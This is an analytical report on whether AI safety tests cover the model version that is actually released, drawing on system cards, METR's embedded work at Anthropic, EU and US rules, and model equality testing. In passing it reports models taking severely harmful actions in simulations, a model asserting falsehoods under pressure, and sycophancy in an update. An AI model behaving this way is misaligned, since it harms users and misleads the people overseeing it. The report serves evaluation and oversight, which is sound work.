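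OpenAI released the o1 system card with o1 to show that the model was safe, but the card's scores came from a weaker model. Mowshowitz found this unacceptable in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He also could not tell whether OpenAI had tested o1 pro, a more powerful setting that it was selling at the same time. He asked the company which results applied to which version and had received no substantive answer two days later.

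A later edition of the card distinguishes the version released on December 5 from a "near-final checkpoint", which OpenAI had used for its tests of dangerous abilities and for outside red-teaming. OpenAI stated that the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and the later changes were incremental improvements in following formats and instructions.

Roon's distinction between certifying and showing off doesn't help OpenAI much. A low score on an unfinished model may be embarrassing in an advertisement, but it is a more serious error in a safety test because it makes the release look less dangerous than it is. Better instruction-following can also greatly affect the results of such tests. When METR tested o1's ability to work as an agent, it judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly.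 A model that follows instructions better might succeed in some of those cases.

OpenAI had rated o1 medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low risk for cyberattacks and autonomy. Mowshowitz thought the low ratings might be wrong, but would have been surprised if o1 belonged in the high category. OpenAI was therefore probably right to conclude that it could release o1, though the same approach would be much riskier for a model nearer to the limit.

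### When results carry over to the release

OpenAI's reasoning about o1 is common, and some version of it is hard to avoid. A developer tests a checkpoint, finds that it is not dangerous enough to hold back, trains it a little more and concludes that the finished model is acceptable too. This holds if four premises are true:

1. The checkpoint's score is a good measure of what the checkpoint could do at its best.
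2. The developer changed little after the test.
3. Those changes had little effect on the ability or behaviour in question.
4. The checkpoint was far enough below the danger level to leave room for any error in the other three.

The argument is a simple sum:

checkpoint's score + ability the test missed + gain from later training < danger level

Suppose a developer, Larch, considers a score of 60 on some test dangerous, and the checkpoint it gave to testers scores 40. Better prompts and tools might have added 8 points, and the remaining training might add 7. The release could then reach 55, so Larch can rely on the earlier test. If the checkpoint had scored 50, the release could reach 65 with the same later training, and Larch would need to test again. Saying that the later changes were small is therefore not enough without also saying how far below the dangerous score the checkpoint was.

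Models seem to be getting closer to the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so even a modest change to a model after testing could push it over one. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for helping people make novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

A test can miss a real difference between two models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three system cards and gives an example. OpenAI reported that o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, but it had used an easier form of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer that used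 the easier form to compare a checkpoint with its release might have wrongly concluded that nothing had changed.

Small changes can also have large effects on behaviour. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The product had kept its name, but a safety test of the previous version would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI noted in its GPT-5 system card that further training changes a model's output more than a new system prompt does. This suggests that retesting is more important after late training than after a prompt change.

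Claude Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, show that behaviour can improve in some ways and worsen in others between neighbouring versions. According to Ticong, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs in one simulation, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic also found that the newer model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. The two models came out about three months apart, so they are an imperfect example of whether test results carry over from one version to the next, but nobody could have predicted both changes from the results for Mythos 5.

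The released o3 scored far below its preview on puzzles, which shows that later changes can also reduce ability. Testing a more capable version than the one released misleads buyers, but in a test for danger it overestimates the risk, which is the safer error. None of these cases shows late training pushing a model over a danger threshold that its checkpoint had been safely below. They are stronger evidence against assuming that a checkpoint's results on behaviour, such as honesty or flattery, also apply to the released model. Results about scientific knowledge should be more stable, since a model learns most of its facts before the last rounds of training.

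Developers can rely less on results from earlier versions by repeating quick tests just before release. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes evaluations throughout training and "a final sweep before model launch". This works for automated tests but is hardly practical for a study in which experts spend days with the model.

Developers can also assume that a model has a dangerous capability before this is proven. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as though it could and activated the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI therefore did not have to prove that the finished model lacked this capability, but it did have to show that the safeguards worked, which requires testing the version that customers will use.

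A third way is to fix the limits in advance. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this conclusion would also apply to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A scope set beforehand is more convincing than a judgement made when the model is ready to ship, because by then the developer has a strong reason to find that the changes were small.

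### Why testers get unfinished models

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so four weeks of outside tests on the final version would delay the release by four weeks, during which a competitor might release something better. Charnock and colleagues accept that long tests can interfere with release schedules and that employees have to spend time supporting the tests. Early access also leaves time to fix problems, and Anthropic has changed its defences in response to AISI's work on early safeguards.

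Developers also have reason to restrict access, particularly to less guarded versions, because of the risk of misuse and leaks. A tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and details about how filters work would help anyone trying to evade them. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and other precautions that auditors use elsewhere.

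Evaluators complain mostly about time and information. METR stressed that it did its o3 work in "only three weeks". For o1, it didn't know the format in which the model had learned to use tools, which probably lowered the scores. Anthropic itself described AISI's access to Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators still typically get only days and often cannot verify what the developer tells them. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

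Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, results from any version not released to the public are confidential. A tester may publish non-commercial research on a generally available version, but needs OpenAI's written approval to publish results from an unreleased checkpoint. OpenAI says it requires approval to check accuracy and protect secrets, and it has approved several such reports. But a tester who wanted to show publicly that a checkpoint and the released version behaved differently would need OpenAI's permission to publish the checkpoint results. The general duty of confidentiality lasts two years, or longer for trade secrets.

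System cards could at least identify the version each result describes. Reed and colleagues compared the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. Its items for developers include naming the exact version they tested, listing the safeguards that were active and stating how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release. Another item is a full account of the prompts, tools and other methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and none of the three cards included one. Without those details, readers can't judge how much ability a test may have missed.

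### Releases without their own tests

Developers sometimes release a product without publishing safety test results for that specific product. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the slower, more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, but its system card covered only the Thinking model. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research.

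Researchers discovered by accident that GPT-5.2 Pro did much better than they expected on a set of biology questions. While testing another model, they had run the questions on Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, at a cost of $6,000. On questions about scientific figures, Pro scored 78.3% without tools, comparable to Claude Opus 4.6's score with tools. The researchers could not find any safety results from OpenAI to compare this with.

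After readers responded, the two added a correction saying that the practice went back at least to o3-pro in 2025 and that Pro products are probably not separate models. They seem to use the same weights as the corresponding Thinking model, with software that runs several attempts in parallel and picks the best. If so, a developer that has shown the underlying model to be safe, even when someone builds clever software around it, has also shown that Pro is safe.

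OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for GPT-5's Pro setting, arguing that the Thinking model's results were "strong proxies." Developers use the same reasoning when they apply a model's test results to a version with further training. The argument has an advantage here because the Pro setting adds computing effort without changing the weights. But extra effort can still raise a score considerably, as o3-preview's 12-point gain from extra attempts showed.

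OpenAI made one exception for GPT-5 and ran its biological tests on the Pro setting as well, because the Thinking model was close to the threshold and parallel attempts could raise some scores. The company thus recognised that the proxy was not good enough when the margin was small, which supports the critics' point. Mahajan and a co-author had no way to check whether OpenAI should have done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro, or had done so without publishing the results. They propose that a team of one to three people run a standard set of safety tests on every major release that lacks a substantial system card. The tests would come after release but would use the version that customers can buy.

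### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use new models internally long before releasing them, and some models are never released. A test just before release comes too late to guard against any danger from this internal use. One worry is that a company's models might speed up its own research so much that model abilities grow faster than anyone can examine them.

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access".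 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Progress on this index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

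Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised Anthropic's estimate of that figure from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He argues that someone who looked only at the public models could have seen a single jump with the first Mythos model and otherwise steady progress. The internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. In effect, the public had been working from a selected set of versions, though Anthropic may have held the others back for reasons unrelated to the trend.

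METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it wrote privately. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. In a fuller, unpublished version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered this more likely too high than too low, but still thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate but gave readers little indication that the estimate was so close to 2.

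Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for acceleration from automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. This kind of assessment covers every model the developer had on a given date, so the developer cannot influence the result by choosing which model to submit.

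The developer can still influence what the public learns. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

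Readers can therefore check only the weaker part of the case. Different ways of analysing the index give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The hidden evidence might settle the matter, but METR warns that much of it also had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

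Cotra (2026) had objected to that kind of trust a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for evaluators simply to verify or audit companies' claims, because there are no settled methods and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Standards can develop only if other researchers can see the evidence and argue about it. This is a good reason to publish more, but it does not answer Anthropic's concern that some details would help competitors move faster, which could increase the danger. To get around this conflict, Mowshowitz suggests that Congress could demand the full report, so that someone besides the company and its chosen evaluator would read it.

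OpenAI has begun a similar arrangement. On November 16, 2026, it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements as a voluntary step with credible partners, but criticizes them for falling short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

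## Laws and standards on which version must be tested

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI work under voluntary agreements, and each company negotiated its own terms. A law or published standard could specify in advance which version a developer must submit, who chooses it, which changes require a new test, and whether the public learns which version the evaluator had. Most existing rules cover only one or two of these points.

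The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed provisions on which version must be tested. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", such as helping people make biological weapons. Signing the Code is a voluntary way to meet those duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be affected, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

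Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The European AI Office, which oversees the Code, has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

The main US laws are state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028.

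### Which version the rules cover

The EU Code states that "there may be many different versions of the same model", which can differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. When a developer assesses a model's risks, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version that many people use.

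Under this definition, Larch must test more than a chatbot with every filter switched on. Under the Code, its testers must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. They must try to draw out the model's full abilities, for example by adjusting how much computing it uses and the software around it, and match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. If Larch relies on safeguards to make the model acceptable, it must also test how well they withstand attack.

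AEF-1 is more general. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The right version therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. This wording suits tests of both abilities and safeguards, but the evaluator and developer have to agree on what is sufficient.

California's SB 53 does not specify which version of a model must be tested. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could base the whole report on tests of an earlier checkpoint, but hiding this could violate SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

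New York's RAISE Act also relies on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have independent third parties audit their catastrophic risk assessments every year, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). But the law requires a yearly audit of the company, not an audit each time it releases a model. A single audit could come after the releases of both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, too late to affect either, though it could reveal whether the company had tested the versions it shipped.

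### Who picks the version and the evaluator

Under all of these rules, the developer keeps most of the choice. The EU Code requires outside evaluation before release in addition to the developer's own tests, but it lets the developer appoint the evaluators. The developer must explain its choice of evaluators to the AI Office and describe the access it gave them.

The Code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The second is when the developer searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception prevents a shortage of experts from blocking every release, but it also gives the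 developer some control over whether an outside test happens.

Outside evaluators should get the same quality of access as the developer's own testers, including enough time. The Code describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods. According to miclchen, AEF-1 describes 20 business days as "often necessary", but only for "substantially novel systems". Neither figure is an absolute minimum, and many of the access periods developers have disclosed were much shorter.

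The Code does more to limit the developer's choice after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This access would let an outsider compare the product with a checkpoint tested earlier. Signatories must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. The access rule does not apply to models that qualify as similarly safe.

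Government institutes in the United States and Britain have depended on developers' cooperation. In August 2024, the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements let the institute test a model, but not stop its release or demand a different version. The drafters of the EU Code remarked that Britain's AI Security Institute "does not even have regulation to enforce". Anthropic could therefore leave the British institute out of testing Mythos 5.1 without giving a reason.

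Industry guidance also leaves the decision to developers. In a report on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI companies, describes outside assessments as something to use "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025).

Under California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, evaluators can earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law does not require developers to use them. Connecticut has set up a pilot in which the state can select up to five such organisations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. If a state selects the evaluator, the developer no longer makes that choice, but the evaluator would still need a right to access the relevant version.

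### What change calls for a new test

The EU Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Afterwards, the developer must repeat the assessment and update its report if something has "materially undermined" its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's abilities or behaviour, "such as through further post-training", access to more tools or more computing effort. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version.

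These examples cover most of the ways language models have differed between test and release. The extra computing effort in GPT-5.4 Pro could require a new assessment even without retraining. Lowering Claude Code's default effort would be much less likely to require one, because it made the model weaker without giving users any new ability.

The developer decides whether the key term, "material", applies. The Code reduces the risk of error by requiring a safety margin that allows for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and for abilities that the tests failed to draw out. The calculation for Larch's checkpoint adds these same two allowances. A developer that has already included expected gains in its margin has a better case for not repeating every test.

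Developers of the most capable models must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, even without an obvious trigger. They can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe for every risk they have identified.

### Treating a new model like an old one

The "similarly safe or safer" exemption lets a developer avoid repeating work when a new version poses no more risk than a version it has already assessed. The comparison is between two single versions, and the developer makes it separately for each risk. The new version must meet three conditions:

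1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new version could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the older version's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

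The older version must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have passed a full assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office. The developer must also have no reason to consider that version's risks unacceptable.

This resembles what many companies already do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes two ways to clear a new model by comparing it with an earlier one. A developer can show that the new model is broadly weaker than one it considered safe without safeguards, or that it is about as capable as one it made safe with safeguards, and then apply similar safeguards. The forum warns that a model with a new kind of ability may need a thorough assessment even if its general benchmark scores are low, for example if it can help with laboratory work in a new way.

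Whether a model meets the benchmark condition depends heavily on which benchmark is used. Compared with o1, for example, o3 would have met it on the easier form of the virology test but not on the harder one. In the copy of the Code on the Future of Life Institute's website, the benchmarks must measure both general abilities and those specific to the risk, but in the Commission's PDF of July 10, 2025, they need only be "relevant". A developer following the looser wording should still use both kinds, since a general benchmark could easily miss an improvement in a narrow, dangerous skill.

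Small changes could also add up. Suppose Larch releases five updates, each two points better on a dangerous skill than the last, and treats every approved version as the reference for the next. Each step might look minor, but the fifth update would be ten points above the original. The Code does not expressly rule this out, but it provides some protection because Larch must still judge each version's total risk against limits it set in advance.

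### Developers' own triggers

Several companies have published rules for when to repeat their tests, and the early rules were based on the amount of training. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

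Numbers like these are easy to check and hard to reinterpret just before a launch. They are also a crude guide to danger, since a short period of training on the right material can change a model's behaviour far more than months of training on something else. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead covers incremental updates if they bring unexpectedly large gains in ability. This criterion is more closely related to danger, but a developer can notice an unexpected gain only if it tests the update in some way. Developers would not have to rely on amounts of training or guesswork if they ran quick automated tests on every version and longer studies when the scores rose. The EU Code also requires lighter tests of this kind at set points throughout a model's life.

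California's SB 53 lets the state enforce the retesting rules that large developers write for themselves. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must also explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report. One danger is that a company with a strict, specific rule faces a greater risk of penalties than one with a vague rule.

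Kalkar and colleagues propose a much stricter standard. They think an evaluator's finding should apply only to the version, components and uses listed in its record, and that the evaluator should review the finding whenever the developer deploys an updated version. They also think a finding about one workplace or group of users should not automatically apply to another. Some of them work for organisations that focus on AI evaluation, so they may benefit from more of it, but their rule would prevent a developer from using an old result as evidence for a new product.

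Making every review as long as the first would also take a lot of time. A developer that updated its model monthly and gave evaluators 20 business days each time would need testing on 240 of the year's roughly 250 business days. Charnock and colleagues suggest a lighter approach for minor updates, in which evaluators can question the model and read its answers but get little other information. They would reserve access to the model's internal workings for large jumps in ability and for cases where the release depends on the result. This would reduce the work, but someone other than the developer would need to be able to challenge its claim that an update was minor.

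### Naming the tested version in public

The EU Code requires developers to tell regulators much more than they must tell the public. The developer's report to the AI Office must describe every version on the market or in use and explain how their risks and safeguards differ. It must include all relevant test results, a comparison of scores across versions, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer may not redact any of this unless national security law requires it.

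The public may get only a summary, which signatories must publish "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The summary must include a high-level description of the results, but the Code does not require it to say which version produced each one. For a similarly safe model, the developer need not publish a summary. Outsiders therefore rely on the AI Office to notice that a test was out of date. The Code's drafters doubted that the office had enough staff and wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people.

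STREAM, the voluntary checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, covers this gap more directly. To meet the minimum in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a developer must do the following:

- state which versions it tested, and label the version used for each result
- identify any tested version that was identical to the one it released
- state whether each version had the full set of safeguards or a reduced set

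To receive full credit, a developer that tested only earlier or alternative versions must also estimate how those versions' abilities differ from the released model's. The later edition of OpenAI's o1 system card disclosed a mismatch between tested and released versions but gave no figure for how much better the released model might do.

Developers vary widely in how well they meet STREAM as a whole. Reed and colleagues applied 23 of its items to the three system cards. Eight items were fully met by at least one card, eight were partly met at best, and seven were not met even partly by any card. For any single benchmark, the o3 card at least partly met at most 11 of 20 applicable items, the Opus 4 card 11 of 23, and the Gemini card 5 of 19. These counts cover the whole checklist, and naming the tested version is only one item on it.

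The companies wrote all three cards before STREAM came out, so the gaps do not show that they ignored it. The three researchers who made the comparison had also helped write STREAM, so they were partly applying their own standard. They let the companies' safety teams comment on the assessments before finishing them. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

Naming a version in a system card helps only if users can match the name to what they are using. *Silent Updates* (2026) sets out criteria for grading companies on this. A company gets credit for traceability only if an outsider can use public information to link the model in its standard programming interface to a specific published safety evaluation. A rolling name such as "latest" is not enough. Another criterion is whether the company has a documented link between updates and new safety tests. If a company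 met all of these criteria, a programmer could find out, without waiting for a regulator, whether the developer had tested the version in use.

### Two more weeks of training

Suppose a developer called Larch has built its most advanced chatbot yet and gives outside evaluators a checkpoint for 20 business days. They conclude that it is not dangerous enough to hold back. Larch then trains it for two more weeks to make it better at programming, and wants to launch the new version the day after training ends.

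Under the EU Code, Larch needs a complete risk assessment before the launch, but it does not have to repeat the parts that are "still appropriate". The extra training had little to do with biology, so Larch could probably keep its earlier biology results if quick tests showed no change. Better programming skills could make the model more useful for cyberattacks, a risk the Code requires every signatory to assess. Larch would probably need new cyber tests, and the outside evaluators would need access to the new version.

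Another 20 business days would delay the launch by four weeks, twice as long as the training took. Larch could argue for less time, because under the Code the time needed depends on the risk and on how new the test method is, and the evaluators would already have their software working. Larch could also seek the exemption for similarly safe models, using the checkpoint as its reference, but only if it had completed a full assessment of the checkpoint and sent the report to the AI Office. Even then, a clear rise in the cyber scores would rule out the exemption for cyber risk.

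Other rules would demand much less:

| Rule | What Larch would have to do |
|---|---|
| EU Code | Reassess any risk for which the old results no longer hold, before launch |
| AEF-1 | Give evaluators suitable access if it commissions another test |
| California's SB 53 | Publish its risk report by launch day and follow its own framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo its next annual audit, which need not come before launch |
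| Government institute agreements | Offer the new version if it has agreed to do so |
| Google DeepMind's 2024 framework | Nothing new, since two weeks is less than three months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Nothing new, unless effective compute had grown fourfold |
| STREAM | State that the tested and released versions differ, and estimate the gap for full credit |

Rules like those in the two company frameworks would have applied to Larch only if it had adopted them itself. California law would then have required Larch to follow them, but its two weeks of training would not have triggered a new test.

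The EU Code is the only rule in the table that clearly makes the launch depend on whether the old results still hold. But Larch, which wants to launch tomorrow, is the one who judges whether they do. Arena's rule for early leaderboard scores is simpler, because it requires the released model to be identical to the tested one. Applied to safety tests, that rule would also forbid Larch from fixing a fault that the evaluators had found.

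### Proposals from late 2026

The FRONTIER AI Act, a US federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by outside organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This would be twice as often as in Illinois. The assessments would still follow the calendar, so Larch could launch its retrained chatbot up to six months before the next one.

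International commitments are weaker. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Larch could sign and still decide that a second test of its chatbot was not appropriate.

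Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory for leading developers, place evaluators inside their laboratories and let the government block risky training. Evaluators inside a company could follow a model through its last weeks of training and ask for the newest version, which would make it harder for Larch to rely on an old checkpoint unnoticed.

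What the evaluators could do would depend on their agreement with the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that such an agreement cover access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the evaluators. It notes that nobody can foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need, and warns that too much developer control over access, notes or records could undermine the evaluator's independence. It also suggests rotating evaluators so that they do not grow too close to the company. For choosing which version to test, the most useful term would be a right to request any checkpoint, including one the developer had not offered.

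David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means established companies shaping the rules to suit themselves, for example by supporting requirements smaller rivals cannot afford. Repeated testing could have this effect, because four weeks of expert work would take up a much larger share of a small company's budget. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers, as New York does with its $500 million revenue threshold. The EU Code offers small companies simpler procedures and help from the AI Office. These measures would not help a rival large enough to face the rules but much poorer than Anthropic.

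Kalkar and colleagues worry about a different kind of capture, in which evaluators come to depend on the companies they assess. They think placing evaluators inside laboratories on the companies' terms could make this worse, and they want to separate who pays for an evaluation from who carries it out. If Larch chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator may lose the next contract if it insists on testing the retrained chatbot. An evaluator paid from a common fund and assigned by a public body could refuse to test the old checkpoint at much less risk.

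## Checking that the shipped model is the tested one

Even an evaluator that can insist on the newest checkpoint usually has to trust the developer to ship it. Arena, for instance, relies on written confirmation. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer may want to submit one version and ship another, because the version that does best in an evaluation may not be the one that sells best.

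They compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the company's cars detected official tests from signs such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need software like this, because developers usually know when a test is taking place and run the model on their own servers.

### Comparing files

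Checking is easiest when the developer publishes the weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a different one. An evaluator that received the weights can record their hash when it tests them. Anyone who later downloads the released model can calculate its hash and compare the two.

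If the hashes match, the two models almost certainly have the same weights. Identical weights can still have different hashes, because saving them in another format or splitting them into a different number of files changes the hash. When the hashes differ, the evaluator can load both copies and compare the weights directly.

Comparing hashes works only if the evaluator had the model's files. An evaluator that tested an unreleased model through the developer's interface has no files from the test to hash, so even if the developer later publishes the weights, it has to compare the models' answers instead.

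### Model equality testing

NIST's validation check can require identical outputs because face recognition software should give the same result every time. A language model usually generates text partly at random, so the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt. An outsider therefore needs many answers from each version to check whether the tested and shipped models are the same.

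Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same set of prompts to a reference version and to the service under test. The null hypothesis is that both give any possible answer with the same probability:

P(answer | prompt) = Q(answer | prompt)

P describes the reference and Q the service. To measure how far apart they are, the auditor compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance, a version of a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, is then:

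distance = average matches within P + average matches within Q − 2 × average matches between P and Q

Suppose two answers from the tested version of Larch's chatbot match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the released version match at 14, and an answer from the tested version matches one from the released version at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the versions were identical, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

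The auditor also has to know how large a distance chance alone could produce. The auditor can estimate this by drawing two samples from the reference, calculating the distance between them and repeating this 1,000 times. If the distance to the service is larger than 95% of those distances, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. When extra reference answers are unavailable, the auditor can pool the two original samples and split them at random many times. This requires fewer reference answers but may detect fewer real differences.

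In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of 10 answers per prompt and at most 50 tokens per answer. The test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarks, which mark text as machine-made, and quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save money. It typically detected these changes about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps.

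### The 2024 audit of Llama providers

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They compared each service with the weights Meta had published, at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and failed it only if it differed from both.

Eleven of the 31 services failed. At the 1% significance level, fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance. All of Perplexity's services failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

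Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its services passed every test. The paper discloses this and says he did the work in his role at Stanford. The researchers published their code and data, so others can check the result.

A failure did not show what a provider had changed or whether the answers were worse. On a programming test, the distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. Two different models could also pass if the sample was too small to reveal the difference.

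These results describe services from 2024, but an evaluator can use the same method to compare a pre-release checkpoint with the released product. The evaluator would need to save the prompts, settings and answers from its first test, because the answers would serve as the reference. Developers' confidentiality terms may prevent it from publishing the comparison.

Without saved answers from an earlier version, a customer can compare only versions that are available now. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a way to test companies that resell access to closed models. The test compares the reseller's service with the developer's official one and requires only ordinary access to both. It can expose a dishonest reseller, but it cannot show whether the official service matches the version that an evaluator tested months earlier.

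### Detecting small changes

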